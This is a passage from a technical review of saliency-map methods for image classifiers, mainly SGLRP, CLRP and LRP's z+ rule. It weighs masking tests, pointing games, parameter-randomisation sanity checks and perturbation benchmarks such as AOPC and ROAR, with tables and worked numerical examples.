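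A chain with three neurons per layer can show this. Suppose the columns of every layer's matrix are (0.75, 0.25, 0), (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) and (0, 0.25, 0.75), so each neuron sends at least half of its relevance to the input directly below it. The target is the middle class, and the other two classes have weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

| Layers | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.10 |
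| 1 | −0.43 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 2 | −0.26 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 8 | −0.04 | 0.00002 | 0.04 |

After two layers, the largest value has moved from the target's input to the one below the weaker rival, because that input is farthest from the stronger rival's. With equal weights, as in CLRP, the middle input would keep the largest value. The example shows that an SGLRP map can change with the class and have a clear peak, yet peak in the wrong place. Because the chain is artificial, it doesn't show how often this happens in a trained network.

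In VGG-16 the convolutional layers converge partly position by position, so the layers above mainly affect the amount of relevance at each position. For SGLRP, that amount is positive where the target's relevance exceeds the weighted relevance of the other classes and negative elsewhere. To the extent that this local convergence holds, the displayed map is a coarse, class-dependent mask multiplied by a fine pattern that doesn't depend on the class. The mask can remove an elephant and keep a zebra, but the crisp stripes shown on the zebra would come from the lower layers and would look much the same in a map for any other class whose mask covered the same place.

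## Do softmax-gradient maps find the evidence for the right class?

An SGLRP map could still be useful if it highlights the right part of the picture, even if the lower layers supply most of its fine detail. Iwana and colleagues tested whether SGLRP maps do this on VGG-16 with 50,000 ImageNet photographs, using two masking tests and a pointing game. They compared SGLRP with LRP, CLRP, Guided Grad-CAM and random points. The three LRP methods used the same redistribution rules, so they differed mainly in their starting relevances. Since the network classified about 70% of the photographs correctly, the correct class was usually also its top prediction.

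### Covering the brightest point

The masking test comes from Gu and colleagues. They made a map for the correct class, found its highest point, replaced the 9 × 9 square around that point (only 81 of the image's 50,176 pixels) with average values from the dataset, and ran the network again. If the point matters for the class, the class's output should fall. The table shows the average fall in the output neuron's activation over the ImageNet validation set.

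| Method | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random point | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Gradient map | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| CLRP, penalising all other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| CLRP, reversing the target's weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |

CLRP did best on AlexNet. On VGG-16, its two versions improved on LRP by only 0.013 and 0.020, while Guided Backpropagation improved on LRP by 0.077.

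Gu and colleagues meant this test to measure class-discriminativeness, yet Guided Backpropagation scores well on it despite giving nearly the same map for a cat and a dog in one photograph. The test uses a single point from each map, and most ImageNet photographs contain one labelled object, so a method only has to find a small spot on that object to which the network responds strongly, without distinguishing one class from another. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) also reports good scores for Guided Backpropagation, which beat the gradient map in a pointing game (39.1% to 37.7%) and in a deletion test (0.142 to 0.174, where lower is better).

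Iwana and colleagues repeated the masking test with squares of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 pixels a side and measured how much the class's probability fell. For the correct class, SGLRP lowered the probability more than LRP and CLRP did at every size. Guided Grad-CAM did slightly better than SGLRP with squares of 5 × 5 pixels or larger.

This test might only show which method finds the most prominent object, so they repeated it for the class with the second-highest probability. In a photograph labelled "spider web", for example, that class might be the spider. SGLRP now did best at every size of covering square, CLRP came second, and Guided Grad-CAM fell behind both. Covering either LRP's highest point or a random point raised the second class's probability, presumably because the square tended to hide part of the object the network ranked first.

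The second-class test is the best evidence for SGLRP in the 2019 paper. A map that stays the same for every class peaks in the same place for the first and second choices, and covering that place will usually lower the first choice's score more. The softmax weights should also help most in this test. Suppose the first class has a probability of 90% and the second 5%. To explain the second class, SGLRP puts 95% of the total penalty on the first, while CLRP puts only 0.1% there.

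CLRP came second even though it penalizes the main competitor only slightly, probably because z+ maps are so similar across classes. Subtracting almost any average of the other maps removes most of the pattern they share.

### Inside the box

The original pointing game uses only a map's highest point. Gu and colleagues found that always pointing at the centre of the image did surprisingly well on ImageNet, so they used a harder test. They kept only the brightest pixels of each map, up to a chosen share of its total relevance, and counted a hit if all of them lay inside the object's bounding box. CLRP clearly beat LRP on both networks, but on VGG-16 Guided Backpropagation beat CLRP when only the very brightest pixels were kept.

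Iwana and colleagues set their threshold by the number of positive pixels instead of the pixels' summed relevance, but they also called the resulting percentage "energy". SGLRP was the most accurate of the LRP methods. Guided Grad-CAM was more accurate than SGLRP below 67% energy and less accurate from 67% upwards. So Guided Grad-CAM's brighter pixels were more reliably inside the box, while SGLRP had fewer faint pixels outside it.

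The percentages are hard to compare across methods because each is a share of the map's own positive pixels. SGLRP sets negative relevance to zero, which can remove a large part of the map before the game starts. If an LRP map has 40,000 positive pixels and an SGLRP map has only 15,000, then 67% is about 26,800 pixels for LRP and 10,050 for SGLRP.

The scoring is also unclear. The paper's formula counts each pixel above the threshold as a hit or a miss. Random points should then score about the box's share of the image, and an even spread of relevance scored 54.7% in Kohlbrenner and colleagues' ImageNet test. But the paper reports a score near zero for random points at every threshold. This would make sense if each image counted as a single hit or miss, as in Gu and colleagues' version. One pixel outside the box would then make the whole image a miss, which would favour any method that deletes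 a lot, even if it deletes part of the object too.

### What the subtraction removes

Iwana and colleagues' example images show both a benefit and a drawback of subtracting other classes. SGLRP removed almost all of the spider from the "spider web" map, and the person and buildings from a "submarine" map. The zebra maps from the deeper networks ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121 looked much like those from VGG-16. On InceptionV3, every LRP-based method gave very sparse maps, and Iwana and colleagues thought the network's complex structure might be the reason.

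SGLRP did badly when the object filled the picture, which leaves no background to take up the negative relevance. It also had trouble when the target was a minor part of the picture, as in a "chocolate sauce" example where the relevance of the other classes overwhelmed the target's. CLRP had the same problem. Gu and colleagues had already noted that, on pictures of several objects, CLRP's maps always changed with the class but did not make sense for every class.

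Independent tests of SGLRP are scarce. Qiu, Jin and Zhang (2023) ran one in *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations*. They used VGG-16 with batch normalisation and the same redistribution rules as Iwana and colleagues. Their faithfulness tests used 2,000 ImageNet photographs:

- Keep the most relevant half of the pixels, blur the rest, and measure the average percentage drop in the class's probability, along with the share of photographs where it rises.
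- Restore the pixels of a blurred photograph in order of relevance (insertion), or blur those of the original in the same order (deletion), and measure the area under the probability curve.

The localisation test used 500 photographs, each with a single bounding box covering at most half the image, and measured the share of relevance inside the box.

| Measure | Better if | LRP | CLRP | SGLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
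| Average drop | lower | 25.5% | 30.6% | 40.6% |
| Photographs with a rise | higher | 25.0% | 24.2% | 21.8% |
| Insertion | higher | 0.553 | 0.567 | 0.517 |
| Deletion | lower | 0.100 | 0.192 | 0.223 |
| Insertion minus deletion | higher | 0.454 | 0.376 | 0.293 |
| Relevance inside the box | higher | 48.4% | 59.5% | 52.1% |

SGLRP came last on every faithfulness measure. It put slightly more of its relevance inside the box than LRP did, but less than CLRP.

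The first two rows are somewhat unfair to the contrastive methods. If fewer than half of a map's pixels were positive, Qiu and colleagues kept only the positive ones, so less of the photograph reached the network. The insertion and deletion tests don't have this problem, because they rank all the pixels, including the negative ones. SGLRP still did worst in them, even though the score was a softmax probability, which should suit SGLRP because it starts from the derivative of a softmax probability.

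Qiu and colleagues attribute the poor results to CLRP and SGLRP removing too much. In some of their examples, SGLRP gives negative relevance to the entire target object, which could make a viewer think the network did not use it. They were promoting their own method, but their explanation fits the failures that Iwana and colleagues reported.

These results are compatible with the 2019 masking tests because those tests used only the highest point of each map. SGLRP may put that point on a feature that distinguishes the target from its closest rival and still delete, or turn negative, much of the remaining evidence. This is especially likely when the two classes are similar, as with the Persian and Siamese cats. Iwana and colleagues thought that SGLRP had an advantage over CLRP in such cases, citing the water ouzel, one of about 60 kinds of bird in the dataset. But CLRP assigns only about 6%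 of its total penalty to the other birds, while SGLRP can assign them nearly all of its penalty.

Qiu and colleagues propose a method that starts from Grad-CAM's weighted feature maps at the last convolutional layer and passes the values down to the pixels using the same rules as the LRP methods. Its insertion-minus-deletion score was 0.521, against 0.293 for SGLRP. This suggests that the z+ rule in the convolutions is not the main cause of SGLRP's low scores.

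### The same weights with gradient methods

Wang and Wang tested the softmax class weights more extensively, but with gradient methods. In their main experiment, they trained VGG-16 further on five datasets of similar-looking classes, including CUB-200, which has 200 species of birds. They selected photographs for which the second most probable class had a probability above 10%. For each of the top two classes, they made one map from the logit and one with weighted contrast. They kept only the pixels with positive values in each map, blurred the others, and measured the class's share of the two classes' combined probability. They also repeated the test keeping only the pixels with negative values.

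Eriksson and colleagues repeated the experiment on CUB-200. Their results for Grad-CAM were:

| Class and pixels kept | Share before | Logit map | Weighted contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| First class, positive | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| First class, negative | 0.712 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| Second class, positive | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| Second class, negative | 0.288 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

When the network was given only the pixels that the logit map marked as evidence for the second class, that class usually still had a smaller share than the first. Switching to weighted contrast raised its average share from 0.461 to 0.759, similar to the change from 0.406 to 0.776 that Wang and Wang had reported. The last rows for each class cover pixels marked as evidence against it, so lower numbers are better. Keeping the pixels that the logit map marked as evidence against the second class raised its share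 from 0.288 to 0.402, while keeping those marked by weighted contrast lowered it to 0.199.

The benefit depends on a second class having a substantial share. When Eriksson and colleagues used only photographs where the second class's share was below 10%, the first class's average share was 0.985. Keeping only the positive pixels gave 0.981 with the logit map and 0.979 with weighted contrast. Keeping only the negative pixels still gave somewhat different results, 0.442 with the logit map and 0.351 with weighted contrast.

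Eriksson and colleagues point out that scoring maps by the probability pₜ favours methods that start from pₜ. The problem is easy to see in the share used here, which for the second class is

p₂/(p₁ + p₂) = 1/(1 + exp(z₁ − z₂))

When two classes hold nearly all the probability, the probability of each depends almost entirely on the difference between their logits. Weighted contrast explains almost exactly that difference, while the ordinary map explains one of the logits. Iwana and colleagues' masking tests use probabilities, so they favour SGLRP. In Gu and colleagues' test, which did not use probabilities, contrast helped much less on VGG-16.

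The maps could have failed the blurring test, however, because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and blurring much of a photograph is a large one. Another of Wang and Wang's experiments is closer to being circular. They shifted the pixels of ImageNet photographs slightly in the direction given by each map, on nine networks. Weighted contrast raised the target's probability and the network's accuracy more than the ordinary gradient did, but following a probability's gradient in small enough steps is bound to raise that probability. Eriksson and colleagues reproduced the pattern after correcting an equation and learning from Wang and Wang that the shift limit had been 0.003, not the published 0.001.

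None of these experiments used the z+ rule. The blurring tests used Grad-CAM and a method that multiplies each activation in the last convolutional layer by its gradient. Eriksson and colleagues added XGradCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM that weights the gradients by the activations. Wang and Wang extend their argument to LRP by treating it as equivalent to Gradient×Input in ReLU networks, but only LRP-0 is. The results therefore support the softmax weights but provide little evidence about the maps that SGLRP produces with z+.

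Wang and Wang found that subtracting the equally weighted average of the other classes left Grad-CAM maps almost unchanged, because positive and negative values from 199 bird classes mostly cancelled. The same subtraction changes CLRP maps a great deal, because the z+ maps of classes with positive logits have no negative values and CLRP's average therefore stays large.

### Does the convergence problem remain?

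The objection that Sixt and colleagues raised against CLRP, that subtraction leaves the convergence itself unresolved, applies equally to SGLRP.

The second-class masking test shows that the small difference between classes that survives the z+ layers carries some information about the class. If it were only noise, masking SGLRP's peaks would have lowered the second class's probability no more than masking random points did. But the test doesn't show that the details of the map depend on the class. VGG-16's last convolutional layer has a 14 × 14 grid, so each cell corresponds to a square of 16 × 16 pixels, larger than any square that Iwana and colleagues masked. A method could choose the right cell for the class and then find a sensitive spot inside it from a pattern that is the same for all classes.

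Guided Grad-CAM works roughly this way. Its fine detail hardly depends on the class, but it still did well when the target was the correct class. The pointing game can't settle this either, because a bounding box doesn't show which details within the object the network used. The tests therefore support using SGLRP to choose a region when classes compete, but they don't answer Sixt and colleagues' objection as it applies to the details inside that region.

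### Other remedies

Zhang and colleagues had already added a contrast to Excitation Backprop in 2016. They changed only the last fully connected layer, using the reversed weights that CLRP's second version later adopted. According to Sixt and colleagues, this makes the maps more sensitive to the class, but they would become insensitive again if the network had more fully connected layers below the last one.

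Another approach keeps the starting relevance and changes the redistribution rules. On grids of four photographs, Rao and colleagues found that LRP composites with larger γ located the right photograph well at every tested layer of both networks. This held even for the z+ rule, the limit of infinite γ. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports pointing-game scores of 0.556 for the gradient map, 0.775 for the ε rule and 0.842 for a composite of the bounded-input, γ and ε rules. The grid results are stronger evidence than these scores that the maps are class-discriminative.

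*Relative Attributing Propagation* (2019) uses negative relevance differently, to mark unimportant parts of the image. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, removing 4,000 pixels with negative relevance, 100 at a time, hardly affected the predictions, while accuracy fell quickly for the other methods. This is good evidence that the pixels were unimportant. But removing evidence for a rival class should raise the target class's probability, so the test doesn't show that the method can separate two competing classes.

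The convergence tests by Sixt and colleagues did not include this method or selective LRP, a variant first used to explain reinforcement learning. *An explainable multi-task deep learning framework for crash severity prediction* applies a method called selective LRP to traffic accidents, passing the output probability back to the input variables. This application does not show whether the method separates classes in images.

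Xie, Li and colleagues (2023) question the choice of rivals in *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification*. One of their photographs shows a cello beside a guitar. The network's probabilities are 83.9% for "cello", 8.1% for "acoustic guitar", 3.6% for "banjo", 2.1% for "violin" and 0.8% for "electric guitar". Of the other four labels, only "violin" refers to the same object as "cello". SGLRP's weights would give "violin" just 13% of the penalty and the three labels for the guitar 78%. The map would therefore mostly explain why the network said "cello" and not "guitar", even though those labels refer to different objects in the photograph.

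Xie and colleagues address the two questions with separate maps. They first cluster classes that often appear together among a network's top choices. One map then contrasts the cello and violin cluster with the guitar cluster, and a second contrasts the cello with the violin inside the region the first map selected.

They tested this on 10,000 ImageNet photographs by deleting the brightest pixels and measuring how quickly a class's output fell relative to those of the other classes in its cluster. Lower scores are better. With Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, separate maps scored 0.00754, maps that contrast each class with all the other top classes scored 0.00719, and the two-stage method scored 0.00578. The method also works with Excitation Backprop, which uses the z+ rule. As base methods on ResNet-50, Excitation Backprop scored 0.00312 and Grad-CAM 0.00311, although it highlighted about twice as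 many pixels.

Xie and colleagues also asked 120 students to match two maps to two easily confused labels, such as "ambulance" and "police van". Guessing would give 50%. The half of the students who had experience with computer vision models were right 45% of the time with separate maps, 57% with an earlier contrastive method and 83% with the two-stage method. The other half were right 40%, 51% and 75% of the time. The study shows that contrast can make maps easier to tell apart. But its maps came from RISE, which masks random parts of the image, so it doesn't test whether SGLRP's maps would help people in the same way.

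## Do the maps depend on what the network has learned?

If the fine detail in a z+ or SGLRP map comes from the lower layers, it should survive when random numbers replace the weights in the upper layers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a way to check this, the parameter randomisation test. Its main version has four steps:

1. Compute the map for an image with the trained network.
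2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random ones and compute the map again, for the same image and class.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no learned weights remain.
4. After each step, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

They measured similarity with SSIM, the index from the random-logit test that equals 1 for identical images, and with the rank correlation between pixel values, both with and without their signs. They also compared edge directions in the two maps. In another version of the test, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others unchanged.

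Everything a network has learned is in its weights. If a map looks the same after those weights are replaced with random ones, it doesn't depend on what the network learned and can't be used to check whether the network learned the wrong thing. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, which can outline a bird convincingly without any network. If the map does change, the weights affect it somehow, but it may still be a poor explanation.

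The gradient map and Grad-CAM changed in their experiments, while Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not. Sixt and colleagues later found a bug in the code that had kept these two methods' maps identical for the early layers. They still found that Guided Backpropagation's map stayed the same when the output layer was random.

Adebayo and colleagues did not test LRP itself, but they tested Gradient×Input, which equals LRP-0 in ReLU networks without biases. On Inception v3, a bird was still visible in the map after they had randomised several blocks of the network, and the rank correlation with the original map stayed high when signs were ignored. This is because an image multiplied by random numbers still looks like the image, especially if it has a black background, which stays at zero whatever the weights are. When signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon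 as the top layers were random, so whether the maps pass the test depends on whether the comparison includes signs.

### Random weights at the top

The three-pixel network shows why the z+ rule might do badly. The network's output weights are 2 and 1, and filter A's weights are 1 and −1. The table shows the maps after other numbers replace one of these pairs.

| Network | LRP-0 | z+ rule |
|---|---|---|
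| Original | (9, −1, 0) | (7, 1, 0) |
| Output weights −1 and 1 | (0, 2, 0) | (1.5, 0.5, 0) |
| Filter A with weights −1 and 1 | (3, −1, 4) | (3, 1, 2) |

The new output weights change the logit to B − A, the same as the second class's logit in the earlier comparison, so the LRP-0 map again changes much more than the z+ map. A new filter changes both maps and gives pixel 3 relevance for the first time.

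Randomising the output layer is much like explaining a class that the network never learned, so given rank-1 convergence, z+ maps should hardly change. Sixt and colleagues confirmed this on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 by randomising the layers from last to first. The SSIM for z+ maps stayed close to 1 even after the randomisation reached the convolutional layers, while the maps from LRP-0, DeepLIFT and the gradient methods changed.

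A random output layer can reverse the sign of the whole z+ map, presumably because the logit becomes negative. They therefore compared the original map with both the new map and its inverse, and kept the higher SSIM. This counts against the z+ rule, but it seems fair, since a map that only changes sign when the output layer is randomized contains almost no information about that layer.

Composites fell in between, as they had in the convergence test. On VGG-16, their maps mostly changed in the brightness of whole regions, but kept the image structure inside each region. Composites did not solve the problem on ResNet-50.

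Sixt and colleagues conclude that a method that ignores the last layer cannot faithfully explain the prediction, because that layer produces the final scores. I find it hard to see how the z+ rule could avoid this problem.

### Why a faithful map might survive

Binder and colleagues, most of whom had helped develop LRP, replied that even a faithful map should partly survive randomisation. They first pointed out that Guided Backpropagation and LRP look worse than the gradient methods in the randomisation test, but better in a test that blurs an image's highest-ranked patches and measures how far the class probability falls. They ran both tests on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and blurring 30 patches in each. In the blurring test, Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly beat the gradient map, Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients.

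Part of their explanation is that randomising from the top down leaves the lower layers intact, so the same neurons remain strongly active and feed the random layers above. Suppose a neuron with random weights has equal numbers of strong and weak inputs, every strong input is at least ten times as large as any weak one, and the strong inputs add up to a positive total. Their theorem then gives the weak inputs at most a 3% chance of contributing more than the strong ones. With 100 times as many weak inputs as strong ones, the bound rises to 25%. Regions with strong activations therefore tend to drive the output of a random network too, and a faithful map should show them.

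They illustrated this on VGG-16 by keeping the network up to layer 12 and randomising the later layers five times. The LRP maps still showed the outlines of a fish, a golf ball and a flagstick. Much of the same structure appeared when they explained the activations at layer 12 directly, with no layers above.

Binder's group used a composite, and the finding that its structure comes from the lower layers matches what Sixt and colleagues saw. The two groups disagree about whether this dependence on the lower layers is a fault. Such a map can correctly show which parts of the image provide evidence to the upper layers, but someone who asks why the network chose "tench" also wants to know how those layers used the evidence.

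Skip connections are another reason a map may stay the same after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues randomised one convolutional layer near the top of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits remained correlated with the original ones because much of the signal bypassed that layer. The LRP map hardly changed either. They ran LRP along each path separately and found that the relevance from the skip connection was practically the same as before, while the weaker relevance from the randomised path changed a great deal. A nearly unchanged map was therefore correct in this case. But this argument only covers a single random layer inside the network, not a random output layer, and it doesn't apply to VGG-16, which has no skip connections.

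Their other objection, which also applied to the random-logit scores, is that SSIM rewards noise. The formula shows why. Apart from a factor that compares average brightness, SSIM for two patches A and B is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_AB is the covariance of the patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the patches are unrelated, the covariance is zero, so the score is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result.

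Both objections are good reasons not to rank methods by this test, and Binder and colleagues recommend using it only to check whether randomisation has any effect on a map. But neither objection explains an SSIM close to 1. About half of random output weights are negative, so many of the contributions to a random logit should be negative too. The z+ rule discards these negative contributions, which hides the difference between the trained output layer and a random one.

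### Repairing the test

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tested two repairs introduced in a 2023 workshop paper, *Sanity Checks Revisited*. They applied the repairs to ten explanation methods, including the z+ rule and the ε rule, each used in every layer. They set ε to 0.000001, which makes the ε rule practically the same as LRP-0.

The smoothed version of the test reduces noise by averaging each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing maps. It also randomises the network's layers from the bottom up. Averaging made the gradient methods look considerably less sensitive to randomisation, as one would expect if noise had inflated their measured sensitivity, and barely affected the z+ rule. But the largest SSIM gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.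 The noise that averaging removes therefore explains only a small part of the gap.

Reversing the order had a larger effect. Every method's maps changed more when the randomisation began at the bottom, although accuracy on ImageNet fell to chance after the first randomised layer in either direction. This included z+ maps, which had seemed almost unaffected from the top down. It is a weak defence of the z+ rule, because the complaint was that z+ maps ignore the upper layers. New filters at the bottom had changed the z+ map of the three-pixel network too.

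The efficient version drops the comparison between maps. It sorts each map's values into 100 bins, computes the entropy of the resulting histogram, and measures how much the entropy rises when the whole network becomes random:

score = (entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

Hedström and colleagues expect a faithful method to score above zero, because a random network's output is less orderly. This score avoids SSIM's bias toward noise, but it is computed from a histogram, which contains no information about where the pixels are. Turning a map upside down would therefore leave its entropy unchanged. A z+ map could keep all its bright regions and still score well if its values became more evenly spread across the histogram.

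LRP has no stable rank under the efficient version of the test. No method ranked first on all four combinations of network and dataset, and the order differed strongly from the one in the original test. Guided Backpropagation moved above the gradient methods. In some settings, the ε rule, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad ranked slightly below maps of random numbers, which should have come last.

The repairs may not have made the test much more reliable where it matters most for LRP. Hedström and colleagues scored each version of the test from 0 to 1 on how well its results stay steady under tiny disturbances and change under large ones. For a group of methods that included the z+ rule, the efficient version scored 0.740 on MNIST digits and the original 0.600, but on VGG-16 the efficient, smoothed and original versions scored 0.651, 0.649 and 0.650.

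Other fields have since adopted the efficient version. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) pairs it with the random-logit test to evaluate explanations of remote-sensing images. This pairing is sensible because the random-logit test checks whether an explanation depends on the class, which a histogram can miss.

The result depends heavily on how the maps are compared. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested six methods other than LRP on a vision transformer. After full randomisation, the maps from the model's own explanation method had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the originals, which on its own would suggest a clear failure. But their rank correlation was −0.163, and the top tenth of the patches overlapped by 10.9%, about what chance would give. Integrated Gradients had a much lower cosine similarity, 0.628, but a higher overlap, 22.5%. The paper calls Integrated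 Gradients the most clearly sensitive method on all four of its measures, but its own figures for rank correlation and overlap contradict this. Smooth maps can have a high cosine similarity without agreeing on which patches matter. This is less of a concern for the z+ results on VGG-16, which were measured with SSIM, a method that compares the pattern within each small area of the image.

### What a pass would mean for SGLRP

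If a method's map stays almost identical when the output layer is random, it cannot explain why the network scored one class above another, though it may still show where the network detected strong features. Uniform z+ maps fail this test. Passing is much weaker evidence than failing, because random noise also passes, and LRP-0 passes partly because its maps are noisy.

There appears to be no published randomisation test of SGLRP. Iwana and colleagues evaluated it with masking and the pointing game. It would probably pass a test that randomises layers from the top down, as the earlier chain of eight two-neuron layers illustrates. Suppose a new output layer swaps the neurons that support the two classes. The z+ map of the target changes from (0.502, 0.498) to (0.498, 0.502), which no viewer would notice. The layers in between mix the relevance just as thoroughly under SGLRP, but SGLRP subtracts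 the other class's map and scales up what remains, so its displayed map changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, found something similar with another way of comparing classes. Their method keeps a pixel only if its score for the explained class is positive and higher than for every other class, or negative and lower than for every other class. With ordinary LRP on VGG-16, a bird remained visible after they randomised several blocks, and their method removed much of it. But with random weights, each class is equally likely to have the highest or lowest score at a pixel, so in a network with 1,000 classes the method blanks almost every pixel. This makes the test easy to pass, even if the map for the trained network is poor.

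A more informative experiment for SGLRP would be to randomise only the fully connected layers of VGG-16 and compare the ranking of pixels within the regions that are bright both before and after. If the ranking stayed the same, the upper layers would determine which region is bright but contribute little to the detail within it.

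## Does removing the relevant pixels change the decision?

A perturbation test changes the image and keeps the network fixed, the reverse of a randomisation test. If a relevance map marks the pixels the decision depended on, overwriting them should quickly lower the class score. Many of the faithfulness scores quoted so far, including Gibaru and Nyiri's for VGG-16, come from such tests.

### Four regions of a photograph

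The basic test has four steps:

1. Divide the image into regions and rank them by relevance.
2. Overwrite the most relevant region, run the network again and record the class score.
3. Overwrite the next region as well, and continue down the ranking.
4. Average the fall in the score over all the steps.

If f(x₀) is the score of the intact image and f(xₖ) the score after k regions, the result after L regions is

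AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σ [f(x₀) − f(xₖ)], with the sum over k = 0 to L

*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced this measure, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). A larger area is better. Many later tests add a second run that removes the least relevant regions first. With a good map, the score should stay high for as long as possible in this run. The tests then measure the area between the two curves.

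Suppose a zebra's head contributes 5 to a logit of 10, its flank 3, its legs 2 and the grass 0. Map A ranks the regions in that order. Map B ranks the grass first, then the legs, the head and the flank.

| Regions overwritten | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A, most relevant first | 10 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |
| Map A, least relevant first | 10 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 6.6 |
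| Map B, most relevant first | 10 | 10 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 6.2 |
| Map B, least relevant first | 10 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3.8 |

Map A has an AOPC of 10 − 3.4 = 6.6, and map B has an AOPC of 3.8. The average gap between the two curves is 3.2 for A and −2.4 for B. A random order would average an AOPC of 5 and a gap of 0.

The score depends only on the order of the regions. Map A would get the same score if it gave the head 99% of the relevance instead of 50%, so the test can't show whether LRP divides the logit in the right proportions. The second run is also redundant in this example because the regions' contributions add up. The region that one run removes in its first step is the one that the other still has after three. In a real network the regions interact, so the two runs can give different results.

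### The comparison that made LRP's name

Samek and his co-authors, five of the six people who had proposed LRP, compared it with the gradient map and Deconvolution on 5,040 images each from ImageNet and two scene collections, SUN397 and MIT Places. CaffeNet classified the ImageNet photographs, and a network of the same design, trained on 2.4 million pictures of 205 kinds of place, classified the scenes. They overwrote 100 squares of 9 × 9 pixels in each image, 15.7% of its area, with random colours, and repeated this ten times to average out the effect of the colours.

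LRP had the largest AOPC on all three collections. Deconvolution came second, clearly ahead of a random order. The gradient map came last, and on SUN397 it did worse than a random order. Samek and colleagues published these scores as curves. Their one table of results gives the average file size of the heatmaps, a rough measure of noise because noisy images compress badly.

| PNG file size (kB) | Gradient map | Deconvolution | LRP |
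|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 | 183 | 166 | 154 |
| ImageNet | 177 | 164 | 154 |
| MIT Places | 183 | 167 | 155 |

The order is the same, but a small file is no evidence of faithfulness. A blank map would give the smallest file of all.

The perturbation test did more than any other early result to establish LRP's reputation. It replaced judgements about which heatmap looked better with a measurement on thousands of images, and later papers adopted the procedure. However, the baselines were weak. The gradient map drops the sign and measures sensitivity, so there is no reason to expect it to rank evidence for a class well. The comparison also left out Gradient×Input and Guided Backpropagation.

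The result also depended on the version of LRP. Samek and colleagues used α2β1 and the ε rule with ε = 0.01 and ε = 100, settings they took from the original LRP paper without tuning. According to the 2017 journal version, *Evaluating the Visualization of What a DNN Has Learned*, ε = 100 did much better than ε = 0.01, which is closer to LRP-0. The journal version adds tests with squares from 1 × 1 to 19 × 19 pixels, in which ε = 1 did best. The ε rule led at every size, but Deconvolution beat the gradient map only with squares of 9 × 9 or larger. Samek and colleagues attribute Deconvolution's dependence on square size to the networks' filters, which are 11 pixels wide. Deconvolution's maps look like filter patterns, and removing a square of about that size eliminates a filter's whole response, while removing a single pixel hardly affects it.

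AOPC also depends on the network. As Samek and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, the AOPC of its maps rose along with its accuracy. A higher AOPC on one network than on another is therefore weak evidence that the explanation method suits the first network better.

### Images unlike any in training

A photograph with 100 squares of coloured noise resembles nothing in the training set, so the score may fall because the image is strange rather than because the relevant pixels are gone. Samek and colleagues chose random colours deliberately. They define a region as relevant if changing it in arbitrary ways lowers the score, and they wanted to see how the classifier behaves on unnatural images too.

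In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. This reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new ResNet-50 trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered photographs still contained most of the information needed to classify them, which the original network couldn't use.

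The proposed remedy, ROAR (remove and retrain), computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. The better the map, the lower the new network's accuracy should be. The researchers trained five networks for each method and each share of pixels removed, from 10% to 90%, on ImageNet, a set of bird photos and a set of food photos.

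The gradient map, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than a random choice of pixels on every dataset, whatever share of pixels was removed. They did no better than an edge filter that does not use the network. Averaging the squared gradients over 15 noisy copies of an image, or taking the variance of the gradients over those copies, did far better than random. Hooker and colleagues did not test LRP, and they warn against extending their results to other methods. The perturbation results for LRP discussed so far all come from networks that were not retrained.

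Retraining solves one problem but creates another, because the map explains the original network and the score comes from the new one. Suppose a classifier recognises zebras only by their stripes, and a perfect map marks the stripes. After the stripes are removed, a new network can learn to recognise zebras by their ears. Its accuracy stays high, so the perfect map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant evidence can hide a good map, which is one reason they test removing several different shares of the pixels.

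Their artificial example shows what is at stake. It has 16 features, which they generated as

x = a · z/10 + d · η + ε/10

Hooker and colleagues tested a linear model on synthetic data with 16 features. The label is the sign of a number z. Only the first four features depend on z, and the other 12 contain only noise. They removed the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, the model's accuracy fell quickly, but with retraining it held until only the four informative features were left. Hooker and colleagues count this in favour of ROAR, which retrains the model after removing features.

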